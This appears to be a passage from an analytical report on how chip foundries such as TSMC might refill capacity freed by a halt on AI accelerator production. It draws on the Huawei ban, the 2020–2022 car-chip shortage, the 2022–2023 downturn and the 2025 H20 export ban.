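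Some of the orders were for stock, as customers who feared supply disruptions were holding more chips than usual. Wei expected this to continue. In October, an analyst worried that rival phone makers were buying too aggressively on the assumption that Huawei would be out of the market the following year. If they had only been stockpiling, TSMC's orders would have slumped once they had enough chips.

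The risk looked smaller by January, when Wei said that TSMC's customers had worked through much of their stock during the fourth quarter and that inventories were close to normal for the season. He still expected customers to hold more stock than they had in the past.

It also helped TSMC that N5 was new, because the company had little N5 capacity to refill after losing Huawei. Late deliveries of manufacturing tools had already slowed the node's expansion, and in July TSMC cut N5's expected share of 2020 revenue from 10% to 8%. One analyst asked whether the loss of Huawei was responsible, but Wei had earlier blamed the tools. By the end of the year, demand for N5 wafers exceeded TSMC's supply.

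### How well the case applies to a halt on AI chips

The ban on Huawei left the demand for phones largely intact. People who could no longer get a Huawei phone could buy another brand, whose processor might well come from TSMC too, so the ban helped create the demand that refilled TSMC's fabs. In July, Wei expected Huawei to keep making phones with standard chips from other designers, which the rule still allowed then.

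A halt on accelerators would have no such effect. If Nvidia couldn't sell accelerators, Google and Amazon couldn't take over its orders, because the halt would apply to them too. Data center owners might buy a few more general-purpose servers, but few people would buy more phones. TSMC would have to find new demand, probably by lowering prices.

Packaging was also easier to adapt in 2020. Other companies' phone processors replaced many of Huawei's, so TSMC and its suppliers could keep using similar packaging and testing equipment. A halt on accelerators would idle the CoWoS packaging lines.

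The comparison also depends on when a halt happens. After Huawei left, TSMC's other customers increased their total spending by about 24% in one quarter, partly because N5 wafers were expensive. A halt in 2025 would have been a smaller shock by this measure, since the other buyers of N5 and N3 wafers would have had to take only about 11% more.

AI probably used at least 30% of combined N3 and N5 capacity in 2026, close to the highest plausible estimate of HiSilicon's share of N7 and N5. But a halt in 2027 might require other customers to increase their N3 orders sevenfold, and TSMC's experience with Huawei gives little reason to expect that they could.

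The comparison is also limited because TSMC lost Huawei while nearly all its main markets were expanding. TSMC planned to raise capital spending from $17.2 billion in 2020 to between $25 billion and $28 billion in 2021. Wei expected high-performance computing to contribute the most growth, with AI accelerators among its main growth areas. A halt would remove what has since become the strongest source of demand for new capacity, leaving TSMC to fill its fabs with orders from slower-growing markets. The downturn of 2022 and 2023 is a better guide to how customers behave when demand is weak.

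Governments could still copy the four-month grace period, which lets the foundry finish wafers it has already started and gives it time to find other orders. For AI chips, however, a grace period would noticeably increase the stock of computing power that a halt is meant to limit. At the 2025 rate, TSMC and other foundries would complete roughly 130,000 to 140,000 wafers of AI chips in four months.

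Companies might also rush to order more before a halt began, as Huawei apparently did, and store any dies they couldn't package in time. Governments could prevent much of this by capping orders as soon as negotiations began, although the foundry would then have less time to fill its lines.

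## The car-chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

While phone and PC makers were filling Huawei's place at TSMC, electronics companies were also taking over capacity that the car industry had given up. Carmakers wanted it back within months, but the shortage lasted more than two years and kept them from building over 12 million vehicles. The wafers freed by a halt on AI chips would do little to relieve a shortage like this one, because the missing chips were mostly old, cheap types that a leading-edge line can't make.

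### How carmakers lost their capacity

Early in the pandemic, car sales fell by as much as 80% in Europe, 70% in China and nearly 50% in the United States, according to McKinsey's *Coping with the auto-semiconductor shortage*. Carmakers closed factories and canceled orders for parts, and the companies that design car chips cut their orders at foundries. The foundries used the freed capacity to make chips for computers and other electronics, which were selling well.

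TSMC's car customers were still cutting orders in the third quarter of 2020. Its automotive revenue fell 23% that quarter and made up 2% of its total revenue, while its phone revenue rose 12%. Car demand recovered suddenly in the fourth quarter, but by then other customers had taken the capacity on many of TSMC's nodes.

Carmakers had little claim on the capacity they had given up. McKinsey notes that they usually commit to buying chips only a few weeks or months ahead. Electronics companies more often sign long-term contracts that oblige them to pay even for chips they no longer want. Carmakers also kept very few chips in stock to save money.

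Carmakers were also minor customers. Frieske and Stieler (2022), in *The "Semiconductor Crisis" as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, calculate that cars accounted for about 11% of the world's chip sales in 2020 and 3% of TSMC's. Communications and data technology accounted for almost 65% of world sales. Some electronics makers were also stockpiling chips because of geopolitical tensions, and McKinsey estimates that the stockpiling added demand equal to a third of all car-chip sales.

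Even a foundry with free capacity could not have supplied chips quickly. Frieske and Stieler put the time from order to delivery at five to eight months, including about three months to make the wafer.

### Government requests and TSMC's response

In December 2020 General Motors and an American car industry group asked Taiwanese officials for more chips, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan chipmakers vow best effort to ease global auto chip shortage*. The European Union, Japan and Germany followed. German economy minister Peter Altmaier wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking her to raise the matter with TSMC (Autoblog, 2021). Wang had already met TSMC executives in December, and she called the company again in January.

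Taiwan's economics ministry asked chipmakers to give car customers extra capacity but did not order them to. TSMC called the shortage its top priority. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company had learned of it in December and started trying to increase supply a month later. He expected TSMC to meet car customers' minimum needs by the end of June 2021 (SemiMedia's *TSMC says it can meet automakers' minimum chip demand by June* (2021)).

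TSMC found the wafers by taking capacity from customers in other industries, according to a company statement in Taipei Times (2021). It concentrated on microcontrollers, small chips that each run one function of a car, such as the windows or the brakes. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that microcontroller output in the first half of the year was about 30% higher than a year earlier. He expected full-year output to rise by close to 60%, to about 30% above its level before the pandemic.

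If TSMC made equal numbers of microcontrollers in each half of 2020, it must have made about three quarters of the additional ones in the second half of 2021. Wei also said that a chip takes at least six months to get from the factory into a car, because it passes through several tiers of suppliers.

Car production losses peaked in the third quarter of 2021, although Wei had expected in July that the shortage would ease greatly for TSMC's customers that quarter. S&P Global Mobility, in *The semiconductor shortage is - mostly - over for the auto industry* (2023), estimates that carmakers lost production of 3.5 million vehicles that quarter, more than 9.5 million in all of 2021, another 3 million in 2022 and about 524,000 in the first half of 2023.

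These figures compare carmakers' announcements with their earlier production plans. The US Department of Commerce gives a lower figure for 2021, nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected. It cites analysts who put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion.

TSMC could not have ended the shortage alone, because other companies make most car chips. A fire in October 2020 closed production lines at the Japanese chipmaker AKM for about a year. A winter storm shut several chip factories in Texas in February 2021, and another fire in March stopped production at Renesas, a major supplier of car chips.

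TSMC needed about six months to meet its car customers' most urgent needs, even though it was only making more chips of existing designs. The car industry needed more than two years to recover. The six-month figure is more relevant to how fast AI chip production could return after a pause, because accelerators have a shorter supply chain and AI companies have far more bargaining power than carmakers did. Long-term contracts with civilian customers could slow that return, just as electronics companies' contracts slowed the return of car chips.

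The shortage also made civilian demand look larger than it was. Carmakers and their suppliers were on course to order enough chips in 2022 for about 120 million cars, although forecasts put sales at 83 million, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor shortage*. Companies order too many chips when they fear they won't get enough. They would have no reason to do so during a halt on AI chips, because capacity would be plentiful.

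### Which chips were missing

In September 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked chipmakers and their customers where supply was falling short, and more than 150 responded. The department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) lists shortages of microcontrollers made on nodes from 40 to 250 nanometers, analog chips made on nodes from 40 to 800 nanometers, and some light sensors and similar parts. All the nodes it names are far behind the leading edge. Typical stocks of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

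Boulay, in *The next automotive semiconductor cycle*, counts about 900 chips in a typical car in 2025, 93% of which still use older nodes.

| Type of chip | Number in a typical car | Usual nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Power and analog chips | More than 700 | 350 to 40 nm |
| Microcontrollers | More than 90 | Mostly 40 nm and older |
| Driver-assistance and cabin processors | A few at most | From about 16 nm to 5 nm or newer |

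Cars use a lot of silicon, but McKinsey expects two thirds of the wafers they need in 2030 to be on nodes of 90 nanometers or older. McKinsey's *Will the supply–demand mismatch persist for automotive semiconductors?* estimates that cars needed the equivalent of 11 million 300-millimeter wafers in 2019 and will need 33 million in 2030. By comparison, the world made only about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025.

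### Why an N3 line can't make them

A 90-nanometer chip is designed to the rules of its own node, so engineers would have to redesign it before an N3 line could make it. For most car chips, the new version would be worse or more expensive.

Power chips have to handle the 12 volts of a car's electrical system or the hundreds of volts in an electric drive, while N3 transistors work at about one volt or less. Much of an analog chip's area can't shrink without breaking the circuit, so making the chip on N3 would use expensive silicon for little benefit.

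Microcontrollers are closer to ordinary processors, but most keep their program in flash memory on the same die, and foundries don't offer flash on N3. In 2021 Liu called 28 nanometers the "sweet spot" for TSMC's embedded memory. Designers could move the memory to a separate chip, but they would also have to change the circuit board. Old factories have also paid off their machines, so they can sell microcontrollers for far less than an N3 line could.

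The redesigned chip would then need to qualify for use in cars. Under AEC-Q100, the industry's standard set of stress tests, engineers run samples at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and put others through repeated heating and cooling. Suppliers build the chip into a module and test the module, and the carmaker then tests it in vehicles.

McKinsey estimates that moving an existing chip to another site usually adds six months and that changing foundries adds a year or more. Qualifying a new supplier takes a long time on top of that. The first N5A car chips probably needed about two years after tape-out, so an N3 microcontroller, which would also have to be redesigned, would probably take longer. McKinsey found that carmakers often have little reason to undertake such a redesign, even when 90-nanometer chips are scarce.

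McKinsey suggests a faster option for some cabin electronics, in which carmakers could use consumer-grade chips that pass additional quality tests. A dashboard screen could then run on a processor much like a tablet's, but this approach would not work for the brakes.

TSMC is adding capacity for older process nodes to serve the car industry, including a factory in Germany. This will increase the supply of ordinary car chips more than extra N3 wafers would.

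### How many leading-edge wafers cars could take

The exceptions are the processors that run driver assistance and cabin screens. Carmakers are replacing many small control units with a few central computers, which need more powerful chips. Rivian has designed its own 5-nanometer processor, and Yole Group lists Li Auto and BYD among the carmakers using chips at 5 nanometers or below.

Cars still accounted for only 4% of TSMC's $40.2 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That is about $1.6 billion across all nodes. If all of it had gone to leading-edge wafers at $20,000 each, it would have bought about 27,000 a month. The actual number of leading-edge wafers for cars must be much lower, because the $1.6 billion includes microcontrollers and other older chips.

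No company publishes how many leading-edge wafers cars use, so this is a rough estimate. Carmakers build about 90 million vehicles a year. If one in ten has a single leading-edge processor with a die of about 250 square millimeters, less than a third the size of an H100's, carmakers would need about 9 million of these processors a year. At about 200 good dies per wafer, that would take about 3,750 wafers a month, or a little over 1% of leading-edge output in 2025.

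The share of cars and the die size are assumptions. If one car in five had two such processors, the total would be 15,000 wafers a month. But Boulay says the more expensive driver-assistance processors start at just over $100, and in this example the N3 wafer alone would cost $100 per good die. This suggests that many car processors have smaller dies and need fewer wafers.

Car-chip sales have grown fast for the car industry but slowly compared with the capacity a halt would free. TSMC's automotive revenue was about $0.5 billion in the second quarter of 2021 and has roughly tripled in the five years since, growing about 25% a year. That revenue includes chips made on older nodes, and some of the growth comes from price increases. Revenue has been flat recently, as it was already about $1.7 billion, or 5% of TSMC's total, in the third quarter of 2025. McKinsey forecast growth of only about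 9% a year for leading-edge car chips from 2021 to 2026.

At 25% annual growth, cars would need fewer than 1,000 additional wafers a month after the first year of a pause, or about 3% of the 32,000 to 35,000 a month that a halt in 2025 would have freed. With the higher starting estimate of 15,000 wafers a month, the share would be about 11%. Both shares would be smaller for a halt in 2027.

Lower prices might speed this up, but probably not by much. Even an expensive processor is a small part of the price of a car, so a discount would hardly affect sales. Carmakers could add driver assistance to cheaper models, but they would also need cameras, software and more of the older chips. To use all the wafers freed by a halt in 2025, carmakers would have had to put an extra leading-edge processor in nearly every new car in the world.

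Cars could become a more important market during a long pause. If their use of leading-edge wafers doubled every year from 3,750 a month, it would reach 30,000 a month after three years. Governments would have to allow for car chips when they defined AI chips, because driver-assistance processors run neural networks and the most powerful ones have large matrix units.

In the short term, a halt might help carmakers more with memory than with processors, because memory makers could switch from HBM back to ordinary DRAM. S&P Global (2026) reports that memory makers are moving advanced capacity to HBM for data centers, which leaves less for the types of memory cars use. Boulay expected cars with advanced driver assistance to need two to four times as much DRAM by 2026.

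## The chip downturn of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, phone and PC makers had too many chips while carmakers were still waiting for theirs. TSMC's N7 lines had filled up again within months of losing Huawei as a customer, but they began to empty in the last quarter of 2022. This time no other customers took the capacity, and much of it was still idle in early 2024.

### How demand fell

Many people had bought phones and computers early in the pandemic and didn't need new ones yet. Phone shipments fell by about 11% in 2022, and PC shipments fell by about 16%. On the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), Wei said inflation and higher interest rates had also reduced demand in every market and region.

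Gaming GPUs were also hurt by a change in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which many buyers had used them to mine. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so miners stopped buying cards and sold their old ones. Nvidia's gaming revenue had already fallen 44% in one quarter that summer, and the company took charges of more than $1 billion, mostly for excess stock. AMD's third-quarter revenue was about $1.1 billion below its forecast, mainly because PC makers were cutting orders.

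Samsung made most of Nvidia's gaming GPUs at the time, so the slump in those GPUs did little direct damage to TSMC. TSMC made AMD's PC processors and gaming GPUs on N7 and N6, an improved version of N7. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC’s Conservative Outlook on 7/6nm Demand Reaffirms Smartphone/PC Weakness* (2022) estimates that computing chips made up 38% of the wafers TSMC shipped on these nodes in 2022 and phone chips made up 32%. The largest customers appeared to be MediaTek, AMD and Qualcomm.

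On the *Q3 2022 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2022), Wei said that customers were still giving TSMC very high forecasts at the start of the year and hadn't seen the downturn coming two quarters ahead. Some had also delayed new products, which he called a big factor in the drop in N7 orders.

Chips kept arriving after demand had dropped, because an advanced chip takes more than four months to make, according to Counterpoint Research. Wei expected chip inventories to peak in the third quarter of 2022, but they kept rising in the fourth, he said on TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023). By July 2023, he expected customers to control them tightly until the end of the year.

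Excess stock makes orders fall further than sales. If a company sells 100 chips a month and has 150 too many, it can clear the excess by cutting its orders to 75 a month for six months. Orders then return to 100, even if sales haven't grown.

### How much N7 capacity stood idle

TSMC doesn't publish utilization by node, but N7's share of revenue is a rough guide to it. The dollar figures for N7 below are slightly too high, because they are its share of wafer revenue multiplied by total revenue, which includes packaging and other services. The percentage changes should be more reliable.

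| Quarter | TSMC revenue | N7 share of wafer revenue | Approximate N7 revenue | Change since third quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2022 | $20.2 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion | |
| Fourth, 2022 | $19.9 billion | 22% | $4.4 billion | −17% |
| First, 2023 | $16.7 billion | 20% | $3.3 billion | −36% |
| Second, 2023 | $15.7 billion | 23% | $3.6 billion | −31% |
| First, 2024 | $18.9 billion | 19% | $3.6 billion | −32% |

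Patel (2023), in *TSMC Says They Will Sidestep The Recession*, estimates that N7 utilization fell to about 83% in the fourth quarter of 2022, assuming the lines had been full in the third. The same method gives about 64% for the first quarter of 2023, much lower than the 80% to 90% Counterpoint Research had forecast in October.

Counterpoint Research put TSMC's N7 and N6 capacity at 145,000 to 150,000 wafers a month. If 36% of it was idle, TSMC could have made another 52,000 to 54,000 wafers a month in early 2023. Halting AI accelerator production in 2025 would have freed only 32,000 to 35,000 wafers a month, although on newer nodes.

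The estimate of idle capacity could be wrong in either direction. If TSMC raised its N7 prices in 2023, it sold fewer wafers for the same revenue, and more capacity was idle than estimated. If it lent some N7 tools to other nodes, less was idle. The first quarter is also usually weak for phone chips. TSMC's phone revenue fell 27% in the first quarter of 2023, but it also fell 16% a year later, a drop TSMC described as seasonal.

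TSMC's profits show that it did have unused capacity. Its gross margin fell from 62.2% to 56.3% in the first quarter of 2023 and then to 54.1% in the second. Huang attributed both declines mainly to lower utilization, and also to exchange rates in the first quarter and electricity prices in the second. By contrast, TSMC's margin had risen slightly after it lost Huawei as a customer.

While N7 lines stood idle, TSMC couldn't make enough N3 wafers to meet demand, partly because toolmakers delivered equipment late. TSMC arranged to use some N5 tools for N3 production, but it couldn't print N3 designs on N7 lines.

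#### Postponed expansion

In October 2022 TSMC responded by dropping plans for an N7 fab in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and cutting its planned capital spending for the year from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. Huang attributed half of the cut to weaker demand and half to late tool deliveries. For 2023 the company budgeted $32 billion to $36 billion, and by July it expected to spend near the lower end of that range.

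These cuts give some support to the argument that a pause would reduce investment in chipmaking and so leave less of an overhang. But the cuts were small, and TSMC kept spending on newer nodes. About 70% of its 2023 budget was for advanced processes, and Huang expected research spending to rise by about 20% (TSMC, *Q4 FY2022 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). TSMC kept investing because it expected demand to return within a year or so. A foundry facing a long or indefinite pause would probably cut much more.

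### The slow recovery

TSMC's executives repeatedly lowered their expectations. In October 2022 Wei predicted that N7 demand would pick up in the second half of 2023 and that TSMC's revenue would grow that year. In January 2023 he expected a milder pickup. In April he said N7 would recover "but slowly", and in July he forecast that TSMC's 2023 revenue would fall about 10%.

Wei planned to fill the N7 lines with other products, such as radio and Wi-Fi chips. Counterpoint Research also listed controllers for solid-state drives. Wei thought filling the lines would take several years, because TSMC had to develop special versions of the process with its customers.

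These products filled little of the gap in the first year. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, N7 regained only about an eighth of the quarterly revenue it had lost. New products may account for even less than that, since some older customers probably ordered more as their inventories shrank.

Car chips didn't offset the lost revenue either. TSMC's automotive revenue rose 5% in the first quarter of 2023 while its phone revenue fell 27%, but car chips accounted for only 7% of its revenue.

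Demand for AI chips was growing quickly but was still too small to make up for the decline in other markets. In July 2023 processors for AI servers brought in about 6% of TSMC's revenue. Wei said the company could make enough wafers for them but didn't have enough CoWoS packaging capacity. It planned to double that capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of that year. A quick restart after a pause would therefore depend on packaging lines as well as wafers.

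N5 recovered much sooner than N7, although Wei insisted that N7's problem was cyclical. N5 revenue fell by about a quarter between the end of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. By the first quarter of 2024 it was about 35% higher than a year earlier, partly because of AI chips, while N7 revenue had risen by less than a tenth. This suggests that excess stock was only part of N7's problem. Phone and PC makers were also moving their new designs to newer nodes.

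On the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), an analyst asked whether TSMC would convert underused N7 capacity to a newer node. Wei said the company had no firm plan to do so because he expected N7 demand to return over the next couple of years. He compared N7 with the 28-nanometer node, which had also been underused for a long time.

By July 2025 the capacity was in use again. Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that supply was very tight on N7 and every newer node. TSMC was using N7 capacity to help make N5 wafers, which was possible because neighboring nodes share 85% to 90% of their tools.

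The N7 lines took somewhere between 18 months and almost three years to fill again, and AI was part of the reason they filled. Wei said N5 was short of capacity because many AI chips still used it. A halt on accelerators would remove that demand.

### Why cheaper wafers don't sell many more devices

TSMC seems to have raised its prices during the downturn rather than cut them to fill idle lines. An analyst on the April 2024 call calculated from the company's revenue and shipments that it had raised prices by about 10% in 2022 and 5% in 2023. Wei declined to discuss prices. The downturn therefore doesn't show how customers would respond to large discounts.

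TSMC had a good reason not to offer discounts. A 10% discount on every N7 wafer would have reduced revenue unless customers bought at least 11% more, and customers with too many chips were unlikely to do that.

Discounts would make more sense once inventories were back to normal, but they would still have little effect on phone prices. Suppose a phone processor measures 100 square millimeters and an N3 wafer yields about 500 good ones. At $20,000 a wafer, the designer pays $40 per processor, or 5% of the price of an $800 phone. A 25% price cut by the foundry could make the phone $10 cheaper if the chip designer and phone maker passed on all the savings.

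The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, a $10 discount would increase phone sales by 1.25%, and even free wafers would increase them by only about 5%. Selling the extra 11% of wafers from a halt in 2025 through phone sales alone would have required an elasticity of more than 2, even if foundries had given the wafers away.

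The relevant price elasticity is that of demand for all phones together. A brand that cuts its prices mostly takes buyers from other brands, which would bring TSMC few extra orders because it already makes the chips for most high-priced phones.

#### Replacing devices sooner

Most buyers of phones and PCs already own one, so sales depend heavily on how long people keep them. If the average owner replaced a phone every three and a half years instead of every four, annual sales would rise by 14%. That increase would have filled the freed lines in 2025, but a $10 discount is unlikely to persuade people to replace their phones six months early. Owners of N3 devices would have to replace them about every seven months to absorb the sevenfold increase in N3 wafers that a halt in 2027 might require.

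A temporary discount could also bring forward purchases that people would have made anyway. Sales would rise at first and then fall, as they did after the pandemic.

New features might shorten the replacement cycle more than lower prices would. In April 2024 Wei expected AI features on phones and PCs to speed up replacement a little, but said this wasn't happening yet. In July 2025 he still described the growth in the number of devices as mild.

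#### Putting more silicon in each device

Foundries might have more success selling larger chips. Wei said in July 2025 that AI features were making the dies in phones and similar devices about 5% to 10% larger. If every civilian chip on a leading-edge node grew by 10%, foundries would need to make about 10% more wafers, almost enough to replace the AI orders of 2025.

This growth would take time, since customers need one to two years to complete a new design, according to Wei. Some of it would happen even without a pause, so a foundry could count only the additional growth caused by lower prices.

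Makers of cheaper phones could also move their processors from older nodes to N3. That would fill N3 lines but take orders from N5, N6 and N7 lines, so the foundry might end up with idle capacity there instead.

### Differences from a halt on AI chips

The downturn began when civilian demand fell, whereas a halt would leave phone and PC makers with about as many customers as before and, at first, no excess stock to clear. Foundries could therefore expect steadier orders than in 2023, unless the end of AI investment also weakened the wider economy.

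But they would still have to find buyers for more chips than civilian customers normally want, and the downturn suggests they would struggle. TSMC had thousands of existing designs, hundreds of customers and a strong incentive to fill its N7 lines, yet about a third of their capacity appears to have been idle for more than a year.

General-purpose servers are the most plausible exception. Liu said in July 2023 that AI processors displace other data center processors while cloud companies' budgets are fixed. In April 2024 Wei said that the largest cloud companies had shifted spending from ordinary servers to AI servers. A halt on accelerators could return some of this money to ordinary servers. TSMC might not get all the orders, since Wei said it had a smaller presence in servers that use only CPUs.

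N7 is an especially relevant comparison for a halt in 2027 because phone makers' move from N3 to N2 resembles their earlier move away from N7. In a halt, however, foundries would have far more capacity to fill than TSMC had on N7.

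## The US ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 AI accelerator in China, and three months later it told the company that sales could resume. This is the closest case to halting accelerators by law and then allowing them again. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that restarting production would take nine months. His estimate was never properly tested, because Nvidia had a large stock of unsold chips and the reopened market in China turned out to be very small.

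### From the ban to the permission to resume

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers and limited its performance to comply with earlier US export controls. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a license to export the chip to China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a regulatory filing by Nvidia (2025). The government was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia couldn't have avoided it by renaming the H20 or slightly redesigning it.

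The rule restricted only exports, so Nvidia could legally have kept making H20s, but it had designed them for a market it could no longer sell to.

TSMC had four months to deliver Huawei's last orders in 2020. Nvidia got no grace period for the H20, as its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, pointed out on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). (The company's fiscal year runs about 11 months ahead of the calendar.) In the quarter that ended on April 27, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule took effect and couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, according to Nvidia (2025). It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supplies it had already promised to buy, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

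On July 14 Nvidia announced that it had applied for a license and expected to get it, according to Caixin Global (2025). Huang said in Beijing two days later that production would take time to ramp up once orders came in, Newsday (2025) reported.

Around July 21, supply chain sources told TrendForce (2025) that they had seen no new H20 orders to suppliers and that existing stock could cover short-term demand. A week later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 new H20s from TSMC, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock. Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in all of 2024, according to the same story, published in The Standard as *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*.

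On July 31, China's cyberspace regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. By late August, some Chinese customers had US licenses, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them, AlphaStreet reports. US officials expected their government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed sales but had published no rule requiring it.

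Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter. Kress said the company had enough supply to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s if the political problems went away, and that it could still build more. Tom's Hardware covered reports that Nvidia was ending H20 production again, soon after the order for 300,000. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips left the Chinese market for a time after the April rule.

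### Did TSMC give the capacity to other customers?

The claim that TSMC had moved its H20 lines to other customers' chips comes from a report by the tech publication The Information. The report also cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said the ban had forced Nvidia to void customer orders and cancel capacity it had booked at TSMC. Reuters summarized the report in The Standard's *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*, but couldn't immediately verify it. Nvidia declined to comment.

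Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge included purchase obligations, which supports the claim that the company canceled orders with suppliers. Its accounts don't show what TSMC did next.

TSMC could plausibly have found another use for the wafers freed by the H20 ban. The H20 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which TSMC makes on its N5 family of processes, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia was selling about 350,000 H20s a quarter before the ban. About 60 dies as large as the H100's fit on a wafer. If 50% to 85% of them worked, the H20 needed roughly 7,000 to 12,000 wafers a quarter, or around 2% of TSMC's N5 output. TSMC's N5 revenue then rose from $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $10.8 billion in the third, so demand was growing fast enough to absorb those wafers easily.

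Some of those wafers may have gone to Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators, which also use the N5 family. Kress said in May that the move from Hopper to Blackwell was nearly complete. Part of the capacity probably went to other AI chips, so this was not a switch from accelerators to civilian chips.

### Where the nine months would go

Huang's nine-month estimate is better documented than the report about TSMC's lines, because several outlets covered his remarks in Beijing. However, their accounts differ. According to The Information, nine months is the time needed to make new chips from scratch after TSMC had reassigned the lines. Engineering Review describes it as the time Nvidia currently needs to get from ordering wafers to delivering finished computing products. In that version, nine months is an ordinary lead time, and the ban made Nvidia start again but didn't lengthen the process.

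The published remarks give only the total. The table divides it up using estimates for the individual steps.

| Step | Approximate time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the logic wafers | 13 to 17 weeks | Inferred from other chips |
| Testing and cutting the wafers | 1 to 4 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate |
| CoWoS packaging, final assembly and final testing | 8 weeks | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Waiting for capacity, late memory and building servers | 10 to 17 weeks | Inferred from what remains of the nine months |

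The low end of the range for wafers is about three months, the usual time for a car chip, although an N5 wafer probably takes longer because it has more layers. The high end is four months, the time TSMC had to finish Huawei's last wafers.

The table has no separate row for HBM because memory makers can produce it while TSMC makes the logic wafers. HBM adds time only if it arrives after the dies are ready for packaging, which was a real risk in the second half of 2025, when HBM was scarce.

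Packaging was less of a problem. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers used only 83% to 86% of CoWoS capacity from the second quarter of 2025 onward. The remaining shortage was mainly in the newer version of CoWoS that Blackwell needs. Hopper chips use an older version, CoWoS-S, which was easier to get.

The last row is the least certain because it contains everything the other rows leave out. Some of it is probably server assembly, since Engineering Review's version of the estimate ends with finished computing products rather than bare chips. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst put the time from starting a wafer to finishing a rack at 12 months, and Huang didn't correct the figure. Nvidia was then selling Blackwell in racks of 72 connected GPUs, which take more work to build than the eight-GPU systems of the Hopper generation.

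Huang also said production would resume only once customers had confirmed enough orders, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025). Any time Nvidia spent collecting those orders would come before the nine months.

If Nvidia placed its order for 300,000 H20s in late July 2025, the chips would have been due around the end of April 2026. At the rate of sales before the ban, the existing stock would have lasted five to six months. Customers would then have waited about three months for new chips, assuming both governments had let sales return to normal.

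### Unsold chips and unused parts

When the ban began, Nvidia's inventory included both finished H20s and H20s that still needed packaging, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won't Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*.

Epoch AI estimates how many H20 chips Nvidia had in stock by dividing the company's disclosed $1.9 billion write-down on H20 inventory by the estimated cost of making each chip. This gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that Reuters reported. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia completed about three quarters of them between February and April, just before or just after the rule took effect.

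The $1.9 billion is less than half of the total charge. The other $2.6 billion or so was presumably for purchase obligations, meaning wafers, memory and other parts that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received. The sudden stop therefore probably cost Nvidia more in these obligations than in finished goods.

Nvidia had expected the charge to reach $5.5 billion. It saved about $1 billion by reusing what Kress called "certain materials" (Fortune, 2025). HBM is the most likely candidate, because it is one of the most expensive parts of an accelerator and Nvidia could have put unused stacks on other chips. Unpackaged dies might also have been reusable, since the H20 is a restricted version of a chip that Nvidia sold elsewhere. But separating a die from its memory for reuse isn't practical once they are packaged together.

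Huang said in May 2025 that the rest of the inventory could not be "sold or repurposed". An analyst quoted by Fortune explained that customers outside China could buy something better, and that selling H20s cheaply might take sales from Nvidia's other products.

That proved too pessimistic. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the write-down (Nvidia, 2025). At Tom's Hardware's price range of $12,000 to $14,000 per chip, that would be around 50,000 chips, or less than a tenth of the stock. Asked in July how much of the written-off inventory Nvidia could recover for China, Huang said it was "probably not 100%, but it's not 0% either".

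AMD similarly wrote down $800 million of inventory of the MI308X, its own accelerator for China, in the second quarter of 2025. It reversed $360 million of that in the fourth quarter, after it received export licenses and sold some of the chips.

A company that writes down its chips still has them in the warehouse. At first, this stock matters more than the fabs to a government that wants a pause to last. The company can ship finished chips within days of getting permission, and it can turn stored dies into accelerators in about ten weeks if it has the memory. The nine-month estimate for new wafers becomes important only after that.

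### The H200 in 2025 and 2026

The same thing happened with the H200, a stronger chip than the H20 and the best of the Hopper generation. After a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2025, US president Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it. By then, Nvidia was making very few H200s because it was concentrating on Blackwell and the upcoming Rubin chips, according to a December Reuters story carried by LexisNexis.

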